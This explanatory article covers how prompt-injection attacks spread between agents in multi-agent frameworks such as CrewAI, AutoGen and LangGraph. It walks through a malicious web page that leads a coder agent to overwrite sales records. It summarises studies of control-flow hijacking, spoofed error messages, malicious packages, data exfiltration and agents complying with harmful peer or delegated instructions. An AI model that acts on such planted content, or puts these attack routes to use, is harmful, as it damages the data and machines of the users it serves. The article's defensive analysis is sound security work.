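# How a compromised AI agent can spread an attack through multi-agent frameworks such as CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph

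## What does lateral movement mean in a system of AI agents?

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents divide a task. One agent might read web pages, another might write and run code, and a third might hand out the work and collect the results. Developers usually build such systems with an *orchestration framework*, a software library that runs the agents, passes text between them and decides which acts next. Well-known frameworks include CrewAI, Microsoft's AutoGen and LangChain's LangGraph.

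Dividing the work can also divide the permissions. An agent that browses the web reads text written by strangers, and an agent that runs code can do damage, so it seems prudent to keep these abilities in separate agents. Early systems combined them. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attack that the firm Positive Security demonstrated on Auto-GPT, one of the first agent programs. The agent opened an attacker's web page and followed an instruction there to download and run a script. One page was enough because the same agent could both read the web and run code. When the roles are split, the page reaches only an agent that cannot run code, and the attack has to spread from there to one that can. Security specialists call this spread *lateral movement*.

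### Agents and the text they read

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An *agent* is a language model that a developer has given a role, instructions and tools, and that a program runs in a loop until the task is done. A tool is a software function, such as one that fetches a web page or runs a command. On each pass through the loop, the model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and may communicate with other agents. A plain model has one input and one output, and Chu argues that a filter on each is enough to protect it. An agent takes in text at many more points.

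A model's *context* is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. For an agent, this usually includes the developer's instructions, the task, the results of earlier tool calls and any messages from other agents. The program may label these parts, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

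Attackers exploit this with *prompt injection*: they place instructions in text that the model will read. The name dates from September 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately so that the input can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists substitutes, including training models to favour real instructions over lookalikes and marking which text is data. In the NCSC's view, all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. These measures can make attacks fail more often, but they cannot guarantee protection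 as a parameterised query does.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by the user's role. In *direct* injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions. In *indirect* injection, which appeared in 2023, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email, and the user becomes the victim when their application retrieves it. The indirect form scales well because one planted page can affect every user whose application opens it.

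### What a framework adds

An orchestration framework connects several of these loops by putting some or all of one agent's output into another agent's context. A *hand-off* is when one agent passes a task to another in this way, with some accompanying text. The system's *topology* is the pattern of which agents may send text to which others, and three patterns are common.

In a chain, the agents work in a fixed order and each one's output becomes the next one's input. In a hub-and-spoke system, a central *orchestrator* assigns subtasks, and the other agents report only to it. In a group chat, all the agents read a shared transcript, and a rule or a model picks the next speaker. The output of an agent that reads the web can therefore reach an agent that runs code through every agent between them in a chain, through the orchestrator in a hub-and-spoke system, or directly from the transcript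 in a group chat. CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph each support more than one of these patterns, and they differ in how much text they pass between agents by default.

An orchestrator may be a conventional program with fixed rules or another language model. If it is a model, it reads the other agents' reports to decide what happens next, and a corrupted report can change that decision. Researchers call this *control-flow hijacking*.

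### A running example

A small shop has ten years of sales records in a file format from its old till, and nobody there remembers how the format works. The owner gives a multi-agent system the folder and asks it to convert the records into spreadsheets. The system has a hub agent connected to two other agents.

| Part | Tools | What it reads | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | None, apart from assigning work | The owner's request and both agents' reports | Subtasks, and the final answer |
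| Researcher | Web search and page fetching; no shell | Its subtask and the pages it opens | A written report |
| Coder | A shell on the machine that holds the records; no web access | Its subtask, with the researcher's findings | Results and error messages |

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, so the coder can do roughly what the owner's account can do on that machine, such as read, change or delete files and start programs.

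In a normal run, the orchestrator first asks the researcher how the format works. The researcher searches, opens a page that documents it, and reports the field order, how the till stored dates and perhaps a recommended conversion method. The orchestrator puts these findings into a brief for the coder, which writes a script, runs it and returns the result. If the script fails, the orchestrator may send the error message back to the researcher and begin another round.

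The coder is useful here only because it acts on what the researcher found. It receives a recommended conversion step in the same brief and the same kind of sentence whether the step came from a legitimate page or a malicious one. No action in the sequence breaks a rule, since the system permits the researcher to read pages and write reports and the coder to run scripts. Chu calls attacks of this kind *emergent*, meaning the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions, not from any one of them.

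### From networks to agents

In ordinary network security, MITRE, which publishes a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, defines lateral movement as the techniques by which adversaries "enter and control remote systems on a network". Attackers seldom start on the machine they want to reach. An attacker might trick a receptionist into opening a malicious attachment, find an administrator's password on her laptop and use it to log in to the payroll server. Or the server might be configured to trust her laptop and accept connections from it without further checks. MITRE notes that attackers can be harder to detect when they use legitimate credentials and tools already on the network than when they bring their own software.

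Attackers can also rely on victims to spread an attack. F5's *Overview of MITRE ATT&CK Tactic* describes intruders who plant or alter files on a shared drive and wait for a legitimate user to open them on another machine. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists this technique as "Taint Shared Content". Of the methods that work on networks, this one most resembles what happens among agents, because the attacker needs no password for the second machine, only a user there who trusts the shared folder.

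Brodt and colleagues put lateral movement sixth in a seven-stage *kill chain* for attacks on AI systems. A kill chain lists the steps an attack typically goes through, and defenders use it to look for places to interrupt one. The seven stages are initial access (the injected text enters a model's context), privilege escalation (the text gets the model past its safety training), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and the attacker's final objective. They call the attacking text *promptware* because it behaves like malware but takes the form of a prompt. An attack can skip stages. The attack in the shop example doesn't need persistence, because everything happens within one task. It may not need privilege escalation either, since Brodt and colleagues point out that initial access can be enough when the injected instruction is one the model would follow anyway,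 and running conversion scripts is the coder's job.

They sort lateral movement by the boundary the attack crosses. Within one application, an agent corrupts the orchestrator's context, which causes another agent to run. Across applications on one device, a compromised agent uses its own application's operating system permissions to trigger other applications. Their example is an attack on Google Assistant that starts with a calendar invitation. Across devices, the attacking text travels in content that another system later reads. The Morris II worm, a research demonstration from March 2024, made email assistants copy its instructions into outgoing messages, which then reached other people's assistants.

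The shop's system falls under movement within one application, where the comparison with networks needs some care. The researcher, the orchestrator and the coder may all run inside one program on one computer, and may even use the same model. Movement here means a change in the tools that the attacker's text can reach, from web search at first to a shell after the hand-off, without any intruder logging in or taking over another machine.

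There is less evidence for movement from agent to agent than for the other forms of lateral movement. Brodt and colleagues classified thirty-six studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Eleven involved some lateral movement, none of them from 2023. Only one of these, *Prompt Infection* (October 2024), describes an attack moving from agent to agent. In the other ten, the attack spread by other means, such as email, code repositories or overly broad permissions.

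### What the attacker controls

A *threat model* sets out what an attacker can and cannot do. In the running example, the attacker controls the text of one web page, which the researcher opens during its work. He cannot change the agents' models, code or instructions. He cannot read or alter the messages between them, and he has no account on the shop's machine. He may know how the popular frameworks work, since their code is public, but he can only guess what the owner asked for from the subject of his page. He succeeds if the coder carries out an action he chose.

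Many published attacks assume more access than the shop's attacker has, which is only a web page. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, for example, introduces an "Agent-in-the-Middle" that intercepts and rewrites the messages between agents. That is a serious attack on a system whose agents talk over a network, but the shop's attacker would first have to gain that control over the messages. Success rates from such experiments, or from ones in which the experimenters rewrote an agent's instructions themselves, therefore don't apply to the shop's attacker.

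The difference also matters for defence. Encryption and signatures stop someone from tampering with messages in transit, but they don't protect against the malicious page, because the orchestrator really did send the coder's brief and nobody altered it on the way. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, Zhang (2026) makes the general point that transport security protects a message in transit but does not ensure that its meaning survives several hops between agents.

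### The confused deputy

The coder is what security engineers have long called a *confused deputy*, a component that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Suppose the caretaker of a block of flats holds a master key. A stranger phones the front desk to report a leak in flat 12, the receptionist writes a work order, and the caretaker opens the door. The stranger didn't need to steal the key. The caretaker was entitled to use it, and he used it for someone with no right to enter because the request came by the usual route and looked like any other. In the shop's system, the page corresponds to the phone call, the researcher and orchestrator together to the receptionist, and the coder to the caretaker.

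The NCSC recommends thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Conventional software can check on whose authority a request arrives, but The Record reports the NCSC's position that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models and that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". This judgement concerns only the model. The NCSC also wants developers to manage the risk through design and operation, which can include limiting what the model is able to do.

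In the shop, the request travels to an agent that already has the access, so no credential moves. In other attacks, a credential moves to an agent that the attacker can reach, much as a stolen password does in a network. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant whose powerful access token for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, leaks during a hand-off to an orchestration agent with fewer rights. An attacker then sends the weaker agent a request, and it uses the leaked token to delete a private project or make it public.

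### How OWASP classifies the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community whose "Top 10" lists many companies use as a security baseline, published a list for agents on 9 December 2025. None of its ten categories is called lateral movement, but two come close. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), illustrates ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", with spoofed messages that misdirect whole groups of agents. In ASI08, "Cascading Failures", false signals pass through automated pipelines "with escalating impact".

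The malicious web page belongs under ASI07 only on a broad reading of the category. Microsoft, some of whose staff reviewed the list, describes ASI07 as spoofing, interception or manipulation of messages through weak authentication or integrity checks, which excludes the shop's case because every message is genuine. Sotiropoulos's slides also include a lack of "semantic validation", meaning that no one checks whether a message's content makes sense for the task, and this does apply to the shop. ASI08 covers the spread on either reading. ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers what the page does to the researcher at the start of the attack, and ASI05, "Unexpected Code Execution", covers what happens in the coder's shell at the end. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named real-world example to six of the ten categories, including ASI01 and ASI05 but not ASI07 or ASI08.

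## How does a malicious web page reach the coder agent?

Text from the attacker's page passes through two agents before it reaches the coder's shell, and each agent rewrites what it receives. For the attack to work, one idea that leads to an action on the shop's machine must survive the rewriting, but the attacker's exact words don't need to.

Suppose the attacker has published a page about the old till's file format. Most of it is accurate, since correct documentation is more likely to turn up in a search. But in one paragraph he falsely claims that files of this age have a damaged index that needs repair before conversion. Below it he gives a short script that supposedly repairs the index but overwrites the sales records. He guesses that people who look up this format want to convert old files, and that whoever does the conversion can run a script.

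### The route, step by step

The researcher is the only agent that sees the page, so any evidence that the page is suspicious, such as an unfamiliar address or a repair step that no other documentation mentions, is only in the researcher's context. But its job is to find out how to convert the files, and the page offers an answer. So it reports the field order, explains how the till stored dates, adds that older files need an index repair first, and includes the script. It has passed on a false claim without breaking any of its instructions or obeying a hidden one.

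For some attacks, it is enough to plant content on a page that an agent retrieves. In 2026, Jie Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this with research agents that retrieve pages written by the public. The agents returned and cited the planted content, although it contained no injected instruction.

The orchestrator then receives the report under the researcher's name. Nothing in the report separates what the researcher checked from what a stranger wrote, and the orchestrator can't compare it with the page, which it never received. The owner wants the files converted, the report mentions a script, and only the coder can run scripts, so the orchestrator writes a brief telling the coder to repair the index with the script and then convert the records.

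The coder receives what looks like an ordinary assignment from the agent that always assigns its work. It runs the script, gets no error message and converts whatever is left. Then it reports that the repair and the conversion succeeded, which is consistent with the information in its context.

| Reader | What it sees | What it doesn't see | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Its subtask, the search results, the whole page and its address | The sales folder | Reports the format and the "repair" step |
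| Orchestrator | The owner's request and the researcher's report | The page | Briefs the coder to repair the index and convert the files |
| Coder | The brief and the sales folder | The page, and any part of the report that the brief leaves out | Runs the script |
| Owner | The final answer and the spreadsheets | The page, the report and the brief, unless the owner opens the logs | Finds out later that records are missing |

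Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, list two properties of multi-agent systems that explain much of this table. The first is partial context. Each agent works with a fragment of the whole, which makes it harder to check things a single agent could check, such as whether a web address is the one the user asked for. The second is what they call telephone-game drift, in which meanings shift and constraints get lost as each agent summarises the previous one's text.

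In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) used current models to measure how much gets lost at a hand-off. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a folder of thirty-five documents about fictional events and asked it questions that the documents answered. Five of the documents were forgeries supporting a wrong answer. Every forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could spot: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the archive reference that all the genuine records carried.

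When the orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, read the folder itself, it pointed out that the forgery had no provenance in all 180 trials and gave the wrong answer once. The researchers then took away its file tools, so it had to delegate the reading to a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's report mentioned the missing provenance in 96 of the 180 trials, and Opus gave the forged answer in 75.

The missing warning seems to explain much of this. Opus was wrong in 54 of the 84 trials where Haiku's report omitted the flaw, and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. Wang and Mannby caution that this is only a correlation, because the experiment didn't control what Haiku included. Haiku's reports omitted the flaw even more often with another forgery, a signed note from a supposed senior archivist, but there the omission made no clear difference to Opus's answers.

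They also simulated what happens after an attacker misleads a worker agent. The worker reports to an aggregator, an agent that writes up other agents' conclusions and never sees the source. Five models, including Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were tested as the aggregator. They repeated a misled worker's error in 751 of 757 cases, and made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker. This isn't surprising, since the aggregator has little to go on except the report. But the shop's orchestrator is in the same position, and a stronger model in that role still couldn't see the source.

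None of these trials ended in a shell command. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the clearest public demonstration of an attack that does. The firm's engineers built a small system with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), another orchestration framework. The user asks the orchestrator to summarise a web page, and the orchestrator assigns this to a web-surfing agent, which opens the page. The page's contents cause the web-surfing agent to hand the work to a code-execution agent, which runs the attacker's code.

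Trail of Bits' example differs from the shop in two ways. ADK gives agents a tool for transferring a task to another agent, so the web-surfing agent could reach the code-execution agent directly. The shop's researcher reports only to the orchestrator, so the attack depends on what the orchestrator decides. The shop is the easier target in the other respect, because its orchestrator was always going to use the coder and the attacker only has to change what the coder runs. Trail of Bits' user wanted a summary, which would normally have involved no code, so the attacker had to bring the code-execution agent into the work.

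Trail of Bits published demonstrations showing that the route exists in a framework that researchers had not previously attacked, but it did not report success rates.

### What can carry the payload

The repair step in the example is a false claim with a code sample attached. An attacker could put the same attack in a different form, and the form affects which agents pass it on.

The simplest way for a malicious page to reach the coder is through an instruction in the researcher's report. The page contains a command addressed to any AI system that reads it, and the researcher either copies the command into its report or writes its own request for the same thing. Model developers have trained against this form of attack the longest. It is also the easiest to recognise, because documentation for a till does not need to address AI systems. Wang and Mannby included such a command among their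 forgeries. The models resisted it wherever they tested it, but some of the forged records, which contained no requests, got through.

A false status or error message exploits the orchestrator's job of clearing obstacles. Agents report their findings, but also whether a step succeeded and what is blocking it. The attacker could make his page look like it failed to load, with a notice that the documentation will appear only after the reader runs a small viewer program. The researcher reports that it couldn't read the documentation and includes the suggested remedy. The orchestrator then assigns the viewer to the coder, because the coder is the agent that can run programs. No agent has to follow a command that conflicts with the owner's request, since running the viewer looks like the way to fulfil it. Malla and Siby describe control-flow hijacking in similar terms, as spoofed error signals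 that travel in the messages between agents.

The attacker's content can reach the coder as an artefact to use: a file, a code sample or the name of a software package. A code sample is more likely than prose to reach the coder unchanged, because a summary of a script won't run, so an agent has to copy the script exactly to preserve the method. If the page instead recommends a conversion library that the attacker has published, the report and the brief need to include only its name, and the coder downloads the harmful code from a public package registry when it installs the library. The coder has no tool for opening web pages, but it can still download a package with a shell command unless someone also blocks the machine's network connection.

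Trail of Bits showed that artefacts can also carry an attack from the code-execution agent back to the web-surfing agent. In one demonstration, the user asks for a summary of a page that contains code. The web-surfing agent passes the code to the code-execution agent, which runs it, creating a second web page on the local machine. A comment in the code leads the code-execution agent to send the web-surfing agent to that page, where it reads and stores a false user preference for running any code it finds on a page. When the user later asks for a summary of an apparently unrelated page, the system follows the stored preference and runs whatever code that page contains.

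An attacker can easily combine these carriers. The false viewer is an error message with an artefact attached, and the repair step could come with an instruction to hurry. The distinction still matters because a defence against one carrier may miss another. For example, a model that refuses commands from web pages has no command to refuse when the page contains only an error notice or a library name.

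### Control-flow hijacking in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

Most later work on this route builds on *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), which starts by distinguishing data from metadata. Data is the material the user's task is about, such as the text of a web page or the contents of a file. Metadata is the information the system uses to coordinate its agents: which agent acted, whether it succeeded, what error it met and what should happen next.

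Conventional software usually keeps data and metadata separate. When a web server answers a request, it sends a numerical status code in a separate field, so the author of a page can't turn a success into a failure by writing "error" in the body text. In a multi-agent system, both data and metadata arrive as text in the orchestrator's context. An attacker who controls only the data on one page can therefore write text that resembles metadata, and the orchestrator may rely on it when choosing which agent acts next.

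The paper defines a successful attack using an *action trace*, an ordered record of which agent acted and what it did. For the shop, a normal trace would list every step from the first research assignment to the conversion script. A hijack occurs when content that an agent read changes this trace so that it includes an action the attacker chose. The definition doesn't depend on what any agent intended or whether it noticed anything wrong. The action also doesn't have to be forbidden. The coder runs a script in both the shop's normal trace and the hijacked one, and the two differ only in the script.

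Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks: Microsoft's AutoGen with three different orchestrators, CrewAI, and MetaGPT, which assigns agents software-company roles. They ran these with four models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families, all released in 2024, and made ten attempts with each variant of the attack. An attempt succeeded if the system carried out the action the attacker wanted, which in most tests meant running the attacker's code on the user's machine. It didn't count as a success if an agent only repeated the attacker's text in a report.

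The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64% for attacks through malicious web pages, depending on the orchestrator. Prompt-injection templates from earlier work succeeded in 0 to 1% of attempts on the same systems. GPT-4o, the most capable OpenAI model tested, was no safer than the average. When all the agents used it, web pages led to code execution in 58 to 90% of trials. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time.

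Some of the averages need correcting. In the March 2025 version, the web averages for AutoGen's three orchestrators are 58%, 64% and 58%, but the plain means of the model scores printed beside them are 67%, 70% and 77%. The printed averages match the results of a different experiment in the same paper, in which the malicious text was in a local file, so the two sets were probably swapped. If so, the web results for AutoGen are 6 to 19 percentage points higher than the printed averages, and the top of the range is 77% instead of 64%. The main finding holds either way, because both sets are far above 1%, but anyone who quotes the 45 to 64% range is probably reporting some file results as web results.

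Each variant was also tried only ten times. If a variant succeeds in six of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Averages across many variants are less uncertain. The small samples matter most when comparing models or orchestrators, where differences of ten or twenty percentage points can easily be due to chance.

The CrewAI tests had a different aim because the agents' code ran inside a container, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Running code there would not give the attacker control of the user's machine, so Triedman and colleagues tested whether the attack could get sensitive data out of the container, and found that it could. A container doesn't protect the data inside it from code that runs there. The shop's sales records must be inside for the coder to convert them, and if the container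 can also open network connections, a hijacked coder can send them out.

Trail of Bits built a version of this attack that doesn't need a complete malicious script. The web-surfing agent, which has already loaded confidential medical records, opens the attacker's page and finds a piece of unfinished code. It fills the gap in the code with the medical data and passes the result to the code-execution agent, which sends the data out when it runs the code.

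### When an agent recognises the attack

In some of Triedman and colleagues' runs, an agent recognised the content as harmful or refused to act on it, but the system still executed the code. This can happen because the web agent's refusal ends only its own turn. The orchestrator still has an unfinished task and now has the web agent's report to read, so the run continues.

In the shop, the researcher might write that the page recommends a repair script that appears to overwrite files, and advise against running it. The orchestrator then has to weigh this one-sentence warning against a user request it has not yet fulfilled, and it may include the script in the coder's brief but leave out the warning. A failed security check can stop an ordinary program, but the researcher's warning is only text, and its effect depends on what the next model does with it.

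A milder version of this occurred in Wang and Mannby's trials, with a much newer model. In the 21 trials mentioned above, Opus 5 gave the forged answer even though Haiku's report included the sign that the record was suspect. This happened with 22% of the reports that included the sign. When Opus 5 read the same records itself, it gave the forged answer in fewer than 1% of trials.

These cases weaken the common argument that a system is safe because each of its models refuses harmful requests when tested separately. Even if those tests are accurate, they don't show whether the rest of the system will carry out a request that one model has refused.

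### Is this different in kind from prompt injection?

Triedman and colleagues present control-flow hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection. Their best evidence is that hijacking succeeded 45–64% of the time, while ordinary injections succeeded only 0–1% of the time in the same systems. If hijacking were ordinary prompt injection with an extra step, one would expect ordinary injections to succeed more often. Hijacking also worked in systems whose individual agents resisted injection.

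Trail of Bits, which reproduced the attack, disagrees about the label and calls it "a variant of prompt injection" aimed at the control flow. There is a good case for this, because this attack and other prompt injections exploit the same weakness that the NCSC describes, even when the model's output is a choice of the next agent.

The comparison of success rates also shows less than it seems to, because the experiment changed both the type of attack and how well the attack suited its target. Triedman and colleagues used the older injection templates unchanged but wrote the hijacking templates around the roles of the agents in the system. A generic command to run code makes little sense to an agent that only reads pages. A message that fits the agent's job and points to another agent able to help is more likely to succeed, for reasons that may have nothing to do with metadata.

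Independent evidence shows that tailoring an attack to its target can, by itself, make a large difference. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The model resisted hijacking attacks from earlier evaluations much better than its predecessor did, but the success rate rose sharply when the testers developed new attacks specifically for it. A success rate near zero for old templates can therefore mean that the templates are out of date. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to tailor ordinary injections to the agents' roles as carefully as the hijacking templates and test both.

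To compare architectures under the same attack, Malla and Siby built the same web assistant twice in CrewAI, as a single agent and as a crew of several, with the same model, tools, browser and task. The attacker controls only the content of web pages. One of their attacks, Telephone Loop, has two stages. The attacker first uses a page to request ordinary-looking information that reveals the roles of the agents in the crew. The attacker then uses those role names in later content to persuade the agents to pass the task to one another in a circle until the system runs out of budget or crashes.

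The attack had no effect on the single agent because there was no other agent to hand the task to. It succeeded against the crew in 80% of runs on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack, detecting it 92% of the time. The difference between the single agent and the crew is good evidence that some harms require more than one agent. The shop attacker can't see the owner's system, but a page containing the right harmless question might get the researcher agent to describe it.

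The other two attacks in the study targeted passwords and session tokens, and both can work on a single agent. For each of the three attacks, the crew was much more vulnerable than the single agent in at least one combination of model and setting. Malla and Siby nevertheless conclude that resistance to the attacks depends mostly on the model.

Wang and Mannby found that Opus 5 gave forged answers in none of 180 trials when it delegated the reading to another copy of Opus 5, compared with 75 when Haiku was the reader. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the signed archivist's note misled GPT-5.6 Sol in none of 180 trials when it read the files itself, in 44 when the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra read them, and in 1 when a second copy of Sol did. The hand-off alone is unlikely to explain these errors, because a more capable reader made so much difference. Even with no other agent involved, however,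 a forged notice of correction misled Sol in 172 of 180 trials.

On this evidence, the mechanism inside each model is the same as in prompt injection, but what the attacker can reach with it differs. In a single agent, the model that reads the page also decides whether to run the code. In the shop, one model reads the page, another decides whether to run the code and a third runs it, and none of them has all the information that the three have between them. This difference matters to anyone testing or defending such a system, even if the label "prompt injection" still fits. Whether it fits depends partly on the definition. The false repair step contains no instruction to the researcher, so it falls outside a strict definition that covers only hidden instructions, but within one that covers any untrusted text with control over a model's behaviour.

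### What has been tried on models of 2026

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are several generations old, so the success rates measured on them are a poor guide to what a current system would do. No one appears to have published a rerun of the code-execution experiment on 2026 models, though two of the studies above come close in different ways.

Malla and Siby's attacker, like the shop's, controlled only web pages. They tested a framework that developers use in practice, with models from late 2025 and early 2026. Their attack changed which agent acted next, which is control-flow hijacking in the plain sense. But the damage in Telephone Loop was a stalled system, and none of the attacker's code ran. Results also differed between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so a rate measured on one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for its successor.

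Wang and Mannby tested even newer models, in unmodified commercial products, and found that false content passes from a weaker reading agent to a stronger deciding one. They measured wrong answers to questions about fictional records. The attack did not transfer to a code repository, where a single search would expose the forgery, and this limit bears directly on the coder. They hypothesize that an agent that delegates the reading is still able to check the content but no longer has occasion to. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the thirty-five files itself and 3.2 when it delegated.

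The shop's coder has access to the sales folder, so it can check whether a script runs and could perhaps notice that the script overwrites files. But it can't check whether the till's index needs repair, because the only source for that claim is a web page it has no tool to open.

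## Why does the receiving agent comply?

The shop's coder agent runs a script without knowing where it came from, though a careful programmer might have asked. Researchers have several explanations for why an agent doesn't ask, and each suggests a different remedy.

The receiving agent may comply because its safety training concentrated on requests from people, so it didn't learn to refuse harmful requests from other agents. If so, the same request should succeed more often when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a person, and more training might fix the problem.

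Or the coder may comply because the request fits its job. The developer set it up to run scripts for the orchestrator, and the brief is a request to run one. If so, it hardly matters who sent the brief. Training can't easily remove this kind of compliance, because a coder that refused such briefs couldn't do its job.

The receiving agent may also comply partly because the hand-off doesn't preserve where the text came from. Attaching a record of the text's origin would remedy this.

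The receiving agent may also defer to an agent that appears to be in charge, such as one labelled "orchestrator" or one that displays the name of a well-regarded model. Anyone who can forge the label, or an approval from its owner, would gain some of its authority.

Finally, models may refuse less whenever they have tools, whoever is asking. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta and Saha, 2026) tested five models on the same harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests that the models refused in chat, 10 to 52% led to unsafe tool calls once tools were available. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) found that models that process images also refused less when they had tools, even though the tools only did harmless things, such as zooming in on a picture.

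All of these explanations could apply to the shop's coder at once. An experiment that changes several of these conditions together can't show which one caused the agent to comply.

### One command, three ways of delivering it

*The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that agents trust one another. The team built agents with LangChain and LangGraph and tried to make them install malware that would give an attacker remote control of the machine.

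In the direct test, the malicious command was in the message to the agent. In the document test, it was hidden in a file in the agent's knowledge base, a store of documents that the agent searches before it answers. When the user asked an innocent question, the agent retrieved the command along with the answer. In the peer test, one agent read the poisoned document and then called a second agent, which had a terminal and a job much like the shop coder's.

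Lupinacci and colleagues published their first version in July 2025 and later revised it, and the figures changed a great deal.

| How the command arrived | Models that complied, first version (17 models) | Models that complied, revised version (18 models) | Prompts that worked, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Poisoned document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
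| Peer agent | 82.4% | 100% | just over 80% |

The models include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so the results are for systems from 2024 and mid-2025. The revised version combined two manipulative messages with three forms of the command and counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six resulting prompts succeeded, so its higher figures don't mean that the models became weaker. Claude 4 Sonnet, the only model that resisted everything in the first version, ran the malware in the revision for one of the six prompts in the direct test, one in the document test and four in the peer test.

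The 94.4% and 100% are therefore the shares of models that an attacker could get past with several tries. The last column covers every combination of model and prompt in the paper's detailed results, so it is closer to the chance that a single attempt works.

In the first version, attacks succeeded more often through documents than through direct messages, and most often through peers. In the revision, documents worked least often. Peers still had the highest success rate, but their lead over direct messages shrank from 41 percentage points to 6, and it is similarly small if one counts prompts instead of models.

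Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser rules to requests from other agents. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because more than the sender changed between the tests. The second agent received the bare command, while in the other two tests the command came inside a message containing, for example, a demand for immediate execution without confirmation, which may make a model more likely to refuse. The second agent's instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so running a peer's command was its stated job. The first version's direct test also asked the agent to look for anything malicious before running the command. Measuring trust alone would require sending the same command to the same agent with the same instructions, and changing only the stated sender.

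A smaller test in the revised paper points towards the job explanation. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds, and tried GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the models passed the malicious command to the tool along with the address. The peer attack failed on all three models because the second agent kept only the address, which was all the tool needed. If the agents trusted their peers blindly, this attack should have worked too. When the researchers supplied a file-search tool that can also start other programs, the peer attack again succeeded on all three models.

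The test gave the agents a terminal and measured whether the model itself would stop the command, which it mostly didn't. A deployed system may also have a container, a permission prompt or a blocked network connection that stops the command after the model issues it, so 100% is not the probability that an attack on a deployed system would succeed. Terminal access is a realistic assumption, though, because the shop's coder needs something like it to do its work. The test's payload was also cruder than the shop attacker's, since it was an encoded program with no plausible purpose. Models that run such a program are unlikely to catch a script that looks like part of the task.

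### What changes when an agent is a subordinate

If the role matters, a model should behave differently as a subordinate than it does alone. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan et al., 2026) tested this on six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 49 openly hazardous tasks. Each model first received the tasks alone. Then a delegating agent received them and could pass work to a subordinate, which saw only the delegated text, not the original request or the delegating agent's reasoning.

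GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of the tasks when working alone and 61.2% when working as the subordinate of a more permissive model. When GPT-5 was both the superior and the subordinate, it fully carried out 36.7%. Ying and colleagues attribute the increase partly to "role-bias compliance", a readiness to follow a superior's instructions.

However, the text changed along with the role. When GPT-5 was the delegating agent, it removed or rewrote the harmful intent in 69.4% of tasks before passing them on. The study counts a task as fully executed if the subordinate does everything in the delegated instruction, so some of that 36.7% may be obedience to instructions that had become harmless. In other cases, the instruction may have stayed harmful but lost the features that would have made the subordinate refuse. The same could happen in the shop, where the orchestrator's brief presents a stranger's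 claim as a routine step.

Malicious tool calls are a less ambiguous measure. When the subordinate agent had tools in a simulated environment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made malicious calls in 34.7% of tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 made them in 65.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made none.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) tests deference more directly. It pairs a requester with a responder, varies which has the higher status, and finds that lower-status agents comply more often with unsafe prompts. Some of the prompts are mild, such as a request for a dirty joke, and none of the tests involved running code. Still, the result is hard to explain by the agent losing track of where a request came from, or by the request fitting the agent's job.

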